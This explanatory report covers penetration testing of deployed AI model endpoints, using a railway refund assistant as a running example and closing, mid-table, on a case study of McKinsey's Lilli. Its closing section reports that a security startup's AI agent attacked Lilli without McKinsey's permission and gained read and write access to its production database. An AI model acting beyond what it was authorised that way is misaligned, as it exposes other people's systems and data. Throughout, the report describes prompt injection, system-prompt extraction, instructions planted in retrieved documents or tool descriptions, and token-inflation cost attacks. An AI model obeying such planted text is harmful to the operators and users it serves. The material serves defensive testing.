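# Penetration testing of AI model endpoints and the security of deployed models

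## What a model endpoint, a penetration test and a controlled change are

A model endpoint is a network address that accepts requests for an AI model and returns the model's outputs. When someone types a question into a company's chat assistant, a program sends the question to such an address and waits for the reply. The endpoint is part of production, the live systems that serve real users. Anyone who can reach the address can send it text, and the model behind it may have access to private documents or to tools that spend money. Companies therefore hire people to attack their endpoints before criminals do, a practice called penetration testing. The testers' findings apply to the system as it stood on the day of the test, so this report also covers how companies change live models.

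A model can have endpoints besides its chat address. In an article contributed to The Hacker News in February 2026, Keeper Security, a vendor of access-control software, also counts the interfaces staff use to update models, the dashboards they use to monitor performance, and the points where a model calls outside services. Keeper sells protection for these endpoints, but its list is sensible, and an attacker may well prefer the update interface to the chat window.

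### One request, five layers

A railway company's app might, for example, contain an assistant. A passenger tells it that her train did not run and asks for a refund. The assistant uses a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The railway does not own the model but rents access to it from a provider through an API (application programming interface), the agreed way for one program to call another.

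*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a service like this into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly and output. The layers are listed from the provider's assets towards the user, but the passenger's request reaches them in a different order.

It first reaches context assembly, where the railway's own program combines the text that the model will process: the passenger's question, refund rules found by searching company documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for and what it must refuse, and is placed before the user's messages. The railway runs this layer and has to protect the prompt, the application logic and any private data included in the text. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack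 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat a system prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover, and so to keep secrets out of it. A deeper weakness is that the railway's instructions, the passenger's message and documents from elsewhere all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. The railway's instructions should outrank the passenger's message, and both should outrank the outside documents, but Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces this ranking.

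The assembled text then goes to the interface, a gateway that the provider runs. The gateway checks the API key (a secret string that identifies the paying customer), applies rate limits and content rules, and counts tokens for the bill. The railway's quota and money are at risk here. Information is also at risk, because the interface determines whether a caller receives only text or also the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens.

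The provider also runs the inference runtime, which sits behind the gateway. Its core is the inference server, the software that loads the model and computes responses. To save money, the server processes requests from several tenants (customers who share the service) in one batch, and it keeps intermediate results to reuse when two requests begin with the same text. The railway's prompts therefore share machines with other tenants' prompts, and one tenant's requests can affect how fast another tenant gets answers. Here the provider has to protect computing capacity and users' data.

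The computation uses the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The weights belong to the model supply layer, along with the training data and the adapters, which are small add-ons to the weights that tailor the model to one customer. The provider also runs this layer, although many of its datasets, model files and software libraries come from third parties.

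The output is the answer on the passenger's screen, and perhaps a call to the railway's refund tool that sends her forty pounds. In this case the output layer runs on the railway's app and payment system. This is where a bad answer leads to lost money or leaked data, even when the fault lies elsewhere. For example, an instruction planted in a web page enters during context assembly and does its damage in the output. Most research has not followed such paths. Of the 120 studies of attacks, defences and measurements that Zhou and colleagues coded, only 7 span more than one layer.

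### Who controls which layer, and who may test it

The railway's arrangement is a public API, in which the provider controls the model supply, runtime and interface, and exposes only the interface. Zhou and colleagues describe three other deployment forms. In a dedicated or private deployment, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Banks, hospitals and public agencies often choose this form. In an intermediated deployment, the customer buys access from a middleman, such as a reseller, who promises that requests will reach a particular provider's model. In a decentralised or edge deployment, different layers, or even pieces of the model, run on machines with different owners.

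These forms matter to a tester because permission comes from whoever owns the target. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards institute, tells testers who receive a list of target addresses to verify first that every public one is under the client's purview. Applied to the layers, this rule means the railway can invite testers to attack its prompt assembly, tools and app, but cannot on its own authority let them attack the provider's runtime, where a clumsy test might also slow down other tenants. A bank that hosts the model on its own servers can let testers attack the runtime too, though the licence for the weights may set limits. If a reseller is involved, there are two companies to ask. In a decentralised deployment there may be many, and a full test may be impractical.

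Control also determines who can fix what the testers find. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, developers can add 20 on top of an unmodified API, while the other 30 require the provider's involvement. A railway that needs the provider to fix a flaw can report it, limit what its own tools will do, or change supplier.

### What a penetration test is

NIST defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly describes an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A penetration test is authorised, unlike a criminal attack, and it goes further than an ordinary review because the tester has to get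 in, or show convincingly how far an intruder would get.

Penetration is harder to define when a system includes a model. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant marks a serious incident as minor. The attacker has stolen no password and altered no database, but the assistant has failed at its job. The researchers propose to call this a penetration too, because someone has feasibly induced behaviour that violates an operational objective, under an explicit threat model (a statement of who the attacker is and what that attacker can do).

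Allahbakhsh and colleagues set conditions so that not every silly answer from a chatbot counts as a breach. There must be a feasible path for an attacker, a defined threat model, observable behaviour, and an objective that this behaviour violates. The definition seems workable if the client and tester write down the objectives beforehand. If they do it afterwards, a tester can turn almost any odd output into a finding. The definition also covers conventional break-ins, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect to remain the most important route in many systems.

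How much the testers know is a separate choice, for which security people use colours. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, apply them to models as follows:

- Black-box access: the tester designs inputs, sends them and studies the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the tester also gets limited information about the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each token.
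- White-box access: the tester gets everything, including the weights, and can retrain the model.

They add a category of their own, outside-the-box access, for documents, source code and deployment details. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigating incidents and define grey-box access differently. For them it means access to logs, system prompts, retrieval stores and records of tool calls, but not to the weights or training data. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has this kind of access. The model's owner typically has white-box access, and a regulator or outside response team has black-box access.

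So the phrase "grey-box test" in a report can mean two different things. The second usage fits an endpoint better, since a company like the railway can share its prompts and logs but has no weights to share. The tester's access affects the findings. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an evaluator study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If an attack fails, a black-box tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack, and those defences have different weak points. NIST also distinguishes tests that start outside the firewall, with little more than a list of addresses, from tests that start inside the network with an ordinary employee's access.

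The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may touch, how and when they may test, and whom to call. A bulletin by NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test starts. The rules may forbid certain tools, confine testing to certain hours, or require the tester to stop before a step that would do damage. These rules matter because, as NIST warns, a penetration test can damage systems or put them out of action, and experience reduces this risk without removing it.

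### Scans, bug bounties and red teams

People often use "penetration test" for activities with other purposes. A vulnerability scan automatically compares a system with a database of known flaws. It is fast, and NIST recommends regular scanning between penetration tests. But a scanner reports only that a flaw may exist, produces many false alarms, and rates each weakness separately. A penetration tester looks for low-risk weaknesses that can combine into a serious one. A scan of the railway's servers might find an outdated library, but it would not detect that the refund assistant accepts passengers' claims without checking them, because the database has no entry for that flaw.

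A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment to outside researchers who report flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends such programmes as a complement to formal penetration tests, because they bring continuous scrutiny from a broad pool of people, with payment tied to impact. But the company does not choose who looks or where they look first, and if a month passes without reports, the system may be sound or nobody may have looked.

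Red teaming is adversarial testing towards a goal. In ordinary security work, a red team simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders learn how to protect a system in real operation, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). In AI, the term often means trying to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws in AI systems, usually in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The paper also notes that the field has no consensus on scope or on criteria for assessment.

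AI red teaming and cyber red teaming overlap little in published work. Sinha and colleagues compared the stages of work reported in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the earlier steps of agreeing terms, scanning and analysing vulnerabilities. No cyber paper described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial teams do, but the gap is wide enough that a buyer should ask what a test covers. A company that pays for "AI red teaming" may get a list of offensive answers and nothing about its gateway, while a penetration test may cover the gateway but not the model's answers.

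### Controlled change

NIST suggested in 2008 that, given the cost and the risk, a penetration test once a year may be enough. That is reasonable advice for a system whose behaviour moves only when its code does. A deployed model can behave differently next Tuesday for reasons that have little to do with code:

| What can change | What it does | Who can change it behind a public API |
|---|---|---|
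| Weights | Turn the input into predictions | The provider; a developer may add training examples where the provider allows it |
| Inference software | Loads the weights, batches requests, reuses stored results | The provider |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the next token comes out of the predictions, and so how varied the answers are | The provider sets defaults; developers can often send their own values |
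| Safety filters | Block certain inputs or outputs | The provider at its gateway, the developer in its app |
| System prompt | Gives the standing instructions | The developer |
| Tools | Let the model's output trigger actions | The developer |
| Retrieval data | Supply documents for the answer | The developer, and anyone who can edit the documents |

Change management is the procedure for controlling such alterations. Someone requests a change and explains its purpose, someone assesses what it could break, and a person with the authority approves it. Engineers test it outside production, then release it, often to a small share of the traffic first (a canary release). They record what changed and when. If the change goes wrong, they return to the previous version (a rollback). Natanzi and Tang count insecure updates and the absence of rollback among the typical weaknesses of deployed language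 models. They also list insiders who make unsafe policy changes or block a rollback, and recommend separation of duties, approval workflows and audit logs to counter them.

The customer does not control the provider's half of the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that silent provider updates make it impossible to reproduce earlier behaviour from outside, and they list proof of the model version as an open problem. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, run by nine commercial providers, that served models from Meta's openly available Llama family. At 11 of them, the distribution of outputs differed from that of Meta's reference weights. The difference alone does not show whether the cause was compressed weights, altered software or something else. The model's name on the invoice is therefore weak evidence of what is running.

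The developer's half can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose the railway's system prompt contains the sentence "Treat what passengers say about their journeys as unverified until the booking system confirms it." After complaints about a cold tone, someone in customer service changes it to "Take passengers at their word about their journeys." The program places that sentence before every passenger's question, so it can immediately affect every answer. The model may now tell passengers who never bought a ticket that they are owed a refund, and the refund may be paid if the refund tool has no check of its own. The program code has not changed, its automated tests still pass, and a vulnerability scan gives the same result as last week. Only a procedure that treats changes to a prompt's wording as changes to production would have had a second person review the new sentence before it affected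 passengers.

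## How a penetration test of a model endpoint is run, and how it differs from an application test

Suppose the railway hires a firm to attack its refund assistant. Much of the test would be familiar to anyone who has tested a website. According to RSI Security's *NIST's Penetration Testing Recommendations Explained*, NIST's 2008 guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and a test of a model endpoint needs all four. But the guide is much older than chat assistants. Even for the testing it was written to cover, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) present it as an overview of key elements, not a complete testing programme.

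For the model itself, testers turn to newer references. One is the *AI Testing Guide* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free material on software security. Version 1.0 lists 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project. Some of its tests, such as those for content bias and explainability, have little to do with break-ins, and none of the 32 titles mentions logins or the separation of tenants. A tester who used only this guide could miss much of the ordinary security testing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a post by the assessment firm Schellman, notes that OWASP's older guide to testing web applications still applies when an application gains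 an AI feature.

Testers also use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has a number, so two teams can tell whether they have found the same kind of attack. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers ordinary intrusions. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), members of Microsoft's AI red team, report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team had run more than 80 operations by October 2024 and labels its attacks with both catalogues whenever it can.

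### Permission and objectives

The scope lists what the testers will attack, and the rules of engagement define how they will attack it. A firm that neglects the pre-engagement stage can expect unsatisfied customers and even legal trouble, according to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*.

Because the railway rents its model, it may also need the provider's consent for the test. The railway's app forwards the testers' messages to the provider's gateway under the railway's API key, so repeated attempts to talk the assistant out of its rules look to the provider like a customer abusing the model. If the provider suspends the key, real passengers lose the assistant too. The railway should read the provider's terms, get written consent for the dates, the account and the kinds of attack, and give the testers a separate key.

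The test would normally stop at the gateway. Schellman notes in the Cloud Security Alliance post that established providers secure their own endpoints and external networks. The customer still has to protect its keys, handle the model's output safely and watch its bill. If the railway wants to know how well the provider separates tenants inside the runtime, it has to ask the provider for evidence.

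*Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), NIST's summary of its manual, suggests reducing the danger by testing duplicates of production systems, working outside business hours and logging everything the testers do. A duplicate of the railway's assistant needs the same model version, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and documents, or the testers will be attacking a different system. The railway can build one by having a copy of its app call the same rented model with the test key and having the refund tool pay from a dummy account.

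The parties also have to agree on what counts as a serious failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the possible harm and work backwards to the paths an attacker could take, because this is more likely to produce a useful finding than starting from a list of attacks. For the railway, the harms might include paying refunds for trains that ran, showing one passenger another's journeys, and receiving a very large bill. An app that used the same model to write birthday poems would need a much shorter test.

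### Mapping the system

In an ordinary test, discovery produces a list of hosts, services and accounts. When testing a model, the testers also list every source of text it reads and everything that acts on its output. For each source, they ask who can edit it. The railway's refund rules might come from a folder open to 200 employees, and a tool might fetch disruption notices from another company's website. Natanzi and Tang describe a realistic attacker who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public page, waits for the application to retrieve it, and uses the model's resulting behaviour to gain more access, a path that a list of network addresses would not show.

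The choice of attacks also depends on the model's abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models often understand encoded text that smaller ones cannot read, so hiding instructions in an encoding may not work against a small model. If the railway later moves to a larger model, attacks that the testers sensibly skipped may work.

From the map the testers draw up a plan. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of a separate OWASP guide, likewise puts the identification of threats before the design of attack scenarios. For the railway, part of the plan might look like this, with ATLAS names and numbers as Zhou and colleagues list them:

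| What could go wrong | What the testers do | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant approves a false refund claim | Hold many conversations from test accounts | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |
| The assistant reveals its standing instructions | Probe what it will disclose about its rules | LLM Meta Prompt Extraction (AML.T0056) |
| One passenger obtains another's data | Put marked dummy records in a second account and look for them from the first | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
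| The API returns more detail than the app needs | Read the raw responses | Exfiltration via ML Inference API (AML.T0024) |
| Someone runs up the railway's bill | Measure a few deliberately expensive requests | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) |

### The interface as an ordinary API

The testers then treat the endpoint as if it had no model behind it. They check whether it answers callers with no key, an expired key or another user's session. They log in as a passenger and try functions meant for staff. With two test accounts, they check whether changing a booking reference in a request returns the other account's journey. They also check what the rate limits count. A limit per IP address does little against someone with many addresses, and a limit on the number of requests may not account for how much computation each one requires.

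Most of these checks give the same result every time. If one passenger can read another's booking, a single demonstration proves the flaw. The programmer adds the missing permission check, and the tester repeats the request to confirm the fix.

Models can expose this kind of flaw in a new way. Natanzi and Tang point out that a retrieval system can leak data even when the model is safe, because users may retrieve documents they have no right to see. The remedy is to check the user's permissions before the search returns anything. A system prompt instruction to keep documents confidential comes too late, because the model has already received the text.

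Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an application that processed videos with generative AI and used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A malicious video file could make the server send requests to addresses inside the company's own network, a flaw called server-side request forgery that was unrelated to the model. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. In 2026, an AI agent acting as a tester also found ordinary software flaws around Lilli, McKinsey's in-house assistant.

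### The model's behaviour

SQL injection is a flaw in older applications that build database commands by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

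Natanzi and Tang define prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. They distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. A passenger who gets a railway's assistant to ignore the refund rules has carried out a prompt injection, even if everything the assistant wrote was harmless.

Testers need less equipment for this than the research literature might suggest. Many papers study gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to an input will push the output towards a chosen result. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well, and sometimes better. They also found that a model's defences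 can vary by type of input. One model usually refused typed illegal requests but was much weaker when the instructions were written inside a picture. A tester therefore has to try every kind of input the endpoint accepts.

Testers also have to decide whether an attack worked. In the booking example this is clear because the other passenger's name is on the screen, but a model's answer may be ambiguous. Testers often use a second model to judge the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine or cybersecurity. Zhou and colleagues say the judging models change over time, so the same answers can receive different scores. The railway can avoid much of this problem by defining success as an event in its own records, such as a call to the refund tool for a train that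 ran.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, cannot replace a penetration test. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) gave ten models from Meta's Llama family 100 adversarial prompts each, ten for each of OWASP's ten risk categories, and asked whether each prompt was safe. One model labelled all ten prompt-injection examples unsafe, and the paper calls it highly resilient to prompt injection. But recognising an attack when asked about it is a different task from resisting the attack while doing another job. The benchmark also had no application, tools or documents to attack. Its results may help someone choose a filter, but they cannot show whether the railway's assistant will pay out.

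### How many tries are enough

An application tester usually expects the same input to give the same result. A model normally draws each token at random from its predictions, so an attack may fail this time and work the next. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), a post by the security firm NVISO, argues that test suites built for deterministic software fail on AI for this kind of reason. A tester cannot promise that an attack will work next time, but she can measure its attack success rate, the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and another tester can check the figure. SC Media, a security trade publication, therefore seems to go too far in calling reproducible exploit development impossible with standard methods.

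If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works 1% of the time, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A tester who tries it once will probably report that it does not work, even though a criminal who can leave a program running overnight will probably get in.

If 100 tries all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which 100 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p of about 2.95%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero. For larger numbers of tries, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of tries.

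| Tries, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that this many tries would miss an attack that works 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost nil |

Shahin and Alsmadi used only ten prompts in each category, which is too few to show much. Even the perfect score on prompt injection is compatible with a model that misses a quarter of similar prompts. That estimate is generous, because it treats the ten prompts as a random sample of all such prompts, when the researchers built the set themselves.

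Making 3,000 attempts is practical if a program does the work. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of an attack, sends them and scores the replies. It can also be used to estimate how likely a failure is. The railway and its provider should agree on the number of attempts beforehand, since 3,000 hostile conversations will use up quota and may set off alarms.

The assumption of independence is roughly right when a program sends identical text to an unchanged model with random sampling. It fails if the operator sets the randomness so low that every reply is the same, because 100 tries then give little more information than one. It fails more seriously when the attacker is a person or a program that learns, because they notice what nearly worked in each refusal and rewrite the next message, so the chance of success depends on earlier attempts.

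For example, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of her first ten tries, and what she learns doubles that chance after every ten. By her fourth batch of ten, the chance per try is 8%, and her chance of at least one success in the 40 tries is about 79%. If she learned nothing, it would be about 33%. The doubling is invented, and real attackers may learn faster or not at all, but the calculation shows why a clean run of fixed prompts can be falsely reassuring. The 3% bound in the table applies only to the attack that the tester repeated, not to a better attack that nobody has written yet.

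Zhou and colleagues report results from two studies that measured how much adapting an attack to a defence matters. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with automated search and human testers, adapting to each defence. They bypassed all twelve, with success rates above 90% against most, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against instructions planted in outside content and bypassed them all, with success rates above 50% against each.

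### Connected tools and retrieved documents

Someone other than the passenger can also attack, by planting instructions in material that the assistant reads for her. This is indirect prompt injection, the mechanism behind EchoLeak, a 2025 case in which the hidden instructions arrived in an email that the model later read. Testers put harmless, clearly marked instructions into the documents and web pages on their map, ask the assistant ordinary questions, and look for signs that it obeyed the instructions, again counting the successes.

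The damage depends on what the model can do. A model that only returns text may give an attacker no equivalent of shell access, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine, as SC Media maintains of AI systems in general. But Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that came close to it in a product with tools. The team used prompt injection to find out which internal functions the product had, planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private user data. A test of only the model or only the server would have missed that combination.

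Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and reveal any private information it holds at the time. With this assumption, a tester doesn't have to spend a week persuading the railway's assistant to ask for an improper refund. She can send the request straight to the refund tool and check whether the tool confirms that the train was cancelled, and whether it takes the passenger's identity from the passenger's login or from whatever name the model supplies. Both checks have definite answers, and a programmer can permanently fix any flaw they reveal in the tool.

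Some designs apply the same idea to the whole application. In CaMeL, one of the defences Zhou and colleagues assess, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program of steps. A second model reads untrusted documents but cannot choose tools. Text planted in a document can therefore give the second model a wrong fact, but it cannot add a step such as sending an email. This design cannot do tasks in which the next step must depend on what the document contains. A railway that wants its assistant to read a letter and decide what to do would have to accept the risk or ask a person to approve the action.

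Many applications now connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. SC Media warns that a compromised tool definition, the text that tells the model what a tool does, can redirect the model's behaviour. So the testers should treat descriptions of tools from other companies as untrusted text, just like the web pages.

### Cost and availability

A model, like a website, gets slower under heavy load. But providers also charge for language models by the token, and an attacker can make a single request produce many tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe inputs that suppress the model's stop signal, so that it keeps writing until it reaches its length limit. In the OverThink attack, decoy puzzles planted in a web page made reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, write far more hidden text while the visible answer stayed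 the same. Responses became up to 18 times slower on one set of questions and up to 46 times slower on another. The railway would pay for the extra tokens, and the passenger might notice only that the assistant was slow.

Limits on the number of requests do not catch this attack because it needs only a few. The testers should look for a cap on tokens per answer, a time limit on each request, a maximum number of tool calls per conversation and a daily spending limit. Then they should check what happens when the assistant reaches one of these limits. If the whole service shuts off for the day, an attacker can use the spending limit to take it down.

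Testers can find this out without flooding the service, by measuring the average cost of a few expensive requests and multiplying it by the number of requests the rate limit allows in a day. According to Radack, an organisation can exclude tests that are known to cause denial of service. A further reason to exclude them when the model is rented is that other tenants use the same machines.

### Did the defenders notice?

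Radack distinguishes overt tests, which the IT staff know about, from covert ones, which only senior management has approved. A covert test shows whether the staff detect the attack and how they respond, but it costs more, carries more risk and does not find every weakness. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party to stop the staff from launching a full response before anyone has checked that the attack is real. With a rented model, the provider's abuse team may also react, so that team needs a contact too.

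Many attacks on a model look like normal use to an ordinary monitoring system. The caller has logged in, the request is well formed and the server returns no error. The railway would notice only if someone watched for other signs, such as one account holding 300 nearly identical conversations about refunds, or a sudden rise in tokens per answer. Even an overt test can show whether the staff could reconstruct the attack afterwards, which requires logs of the message, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the model version. These logs may hold passengers' personal data, so the testers should also check whether the logs can be read without permission.

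### Report, fix and retest

For a missing permission check, the report gives the request, the response and the cause, but a finding about the model's behaviour needs more detail. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. A useful report would add the exact text, the model version, the sampling settings, the version of the system prompt, the number of tries and successes, and how the testers judged success. It should also include how long they spent adapting the attack, since failing after a month is a different result from failing after an afternoon. Radack advises organisations to protect the test data, destroy what they no longer need, and look for root causes, which may lie in training or procedures as well as in software.

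The two kinds of testing differ most in the repair. Suppose an attack on the railway's assistant worked in 30 of 100 tries. A developer rewrites the system prompt and adds a filter, and the attack then works in 1 of 100. If the true rate is now 1%, an attacker who makes 100 tries still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that such measures reduce the risk without eliminating it. They cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and they warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

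So the railway should also fix the refund tool. If the tool refuses every claim for a train that ran, this fraud will fail even when the assistant is fooled. Some harms have no such check, such as an assistant giving dangerous medical advice, which no database lookup will stop. For those, the company has to manage how often attacks succeed.

A retest has to include variations on the original attack as well as the attack itself, because a filter may block only the original wording. Someone who knows how the fix works should also try new attacks against it. The testers should run ordinary passengers' questions too, because a filter that blocks every mention of refunds would pass the security test but stop passengers from getting help with refunds.

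Even a good test result can go out of date when the model is updated. If the provider changes the weights on Tuesday, Monday's 300 failed attacks were run against a different model. Standards and contracts may set how often a company must test, but a change to any of the model's components is a reason to test sooner. SC Media recommends recording a baseline at deployment and repeating adversarial tests periodically to detect drift. The railway can also save every successful attack from past tests and rerun them before each of its own changes, though this will only catch old problems that return.

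Noticing the provider's changes is harder. Zhou and colleagues describe model equality testing, a statistical method that compares samples of a service's answers with reference samples. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical one about three times in four. For a closed model like the railway's, the only reference is the service's own earlier answers. If the test detected a change, the railway would know to retest but not what had changed.

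### How thin the evidence is

Much of testers' advice about defences is based on studies done under easier conditions than production. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 52 mainly present attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defence studies (30%). Researchers tested most of the defences only on models they controlled, so these papers don't show how well the defences would work on the commercial APIs that most applications use.

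The research is also concentrated on a few questions. Behavioural integrity, or whether a model follows its provider's and developer's rules, is a subject of 53 studies (44.2%). Three other goals together account for 16 studies: getting the model and the bill that the customer agreed to, keeping the service available at a bounded cost, and being able to trace responsibility. None of the 50 defences is aimed at cost attacks, so a company that wants protection against them will have to rely on spending caps and similar engineering, with little published evidence on how well they work.

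Even on behaviour, the topic with the most defences, the tests are often weak. Of the 20 defences in that group, 5 had a full evaluation against attackers who adapt, 7 had a partial one and 8 had none. Nasr and Zhan and their colleagues broke other defences, so a vendor's claim of a near-zero attack success rate should carry little weight unless someone who knew how the product works tried to break it.

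These percentages describe one collection of papers. Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies on behavioural integrity, so that topic's true share of the field is probably even larger. The collection is less complete for 2025 and 2026, and its two coders agreed least often on whether an evaluation was adaptive. Companies may run better tests that they never publish, a possibility that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) acknowledges for AI red teaming in industry. But a buyer cannot count unpublished tests as evidence without seeing the results.

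### One exercise or two?

Practitioners disagree about whether penetration testing and AI red teaming should be one exercise. SC Media argues for separate exercises because the two differ in their targets, the skills they require and what counts as success. Penetration testers attack code and infrastructure, while AI red teamers attack the model's behaviour.

In the Cloud Security Alliance post, Schellman treats "AI red teaming" as another name for a penetration test that includes AI, and suggests testing the AI alongside a company's existing quarterly or annual tests. Schellman sells such tests, and one combined engagement is easier to sell. Microsoft's experience provides a better argument for combining them. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore filters, databases and cloud resources will miss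 weaknesses that real attackers could use. The data theft they carried out required both prompt injection and code execution. Two firms testing the model and the server separately might each have reported only a minor finding.

Some of what people call red teaming doesn't simulate an intruder. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how a chatbot responds to users in distress, and whether an image generator assumes that a secretary is a woman. Network specialists have no special competence to judge either. Feffer and Sinha say that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but they warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre.

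For a product like the railway's assistant, a single engagement covering everything an attacker could do seems the better choice, with specialists in both fields on the team and one shared map of the system. Tests of fairness, tone and care for vulnerable users can run separately, with different experts. The main practical danger of the combined engagement is that attempts to manipulate a model have no natural end and can easily use up the days set aside for testing the permissions and the refund tool. The contract should therefore reserve time for each.

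## McKinsey's Lilli, 2026: ordinary software flaws around a model

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a London security startup, attacked Lilli, the in-house assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey had not hired CodeWall and learned of the test only afterwards. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database in two hours.

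McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. Consultants use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search the firm's past research, and CodeWall says they send it more than 500,000 prompts a month. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* lists security as one of five criteria for its development.

### How the agent got in

The agent first found the documentation for Lilli's API, which anyone on the internet could read. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, each an address for one function of the application. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those saved users' searches to the database.

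A request to such an endpoint usually arrives as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A search might have a field named "topic" with the value "airline mergers". Lilli's developers had protected the values against SQL injection in the standard way, by keeping them separate from the database command. But the program inserted the field names directly into the command, so a caller could change what the command did by inventing a field name.

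This mistake is easy to make. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the standard protection covers only values. Table and column names are part of the command itself, so a program that accepts them from a caller has to check them against a fixed list. D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent, which suggested that the names were ending up in the database command. CodeWall says the agent then made fifteen attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until the database returned real data. The agent also found that it could read individual employees' search histories, because the application did not check whether a caller was allowed to see the requested record.

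CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, which did not find the injection. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed it for more than two years. In an independent analysis, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026) finds this plausible because most tools put test inputs into values, not field names. But CodeWall does not give the scanner's settings and has published nothing showing that the faulty endpoint was as old as Lilli.

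### From discovery to disclosure

CodeWall's timeline and McKinsey's statement give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The agent finds the injection, and CodeWall confirms the full chain and documents 27 findings |
| 1 March | CodeWall emails McKinsey's security team |
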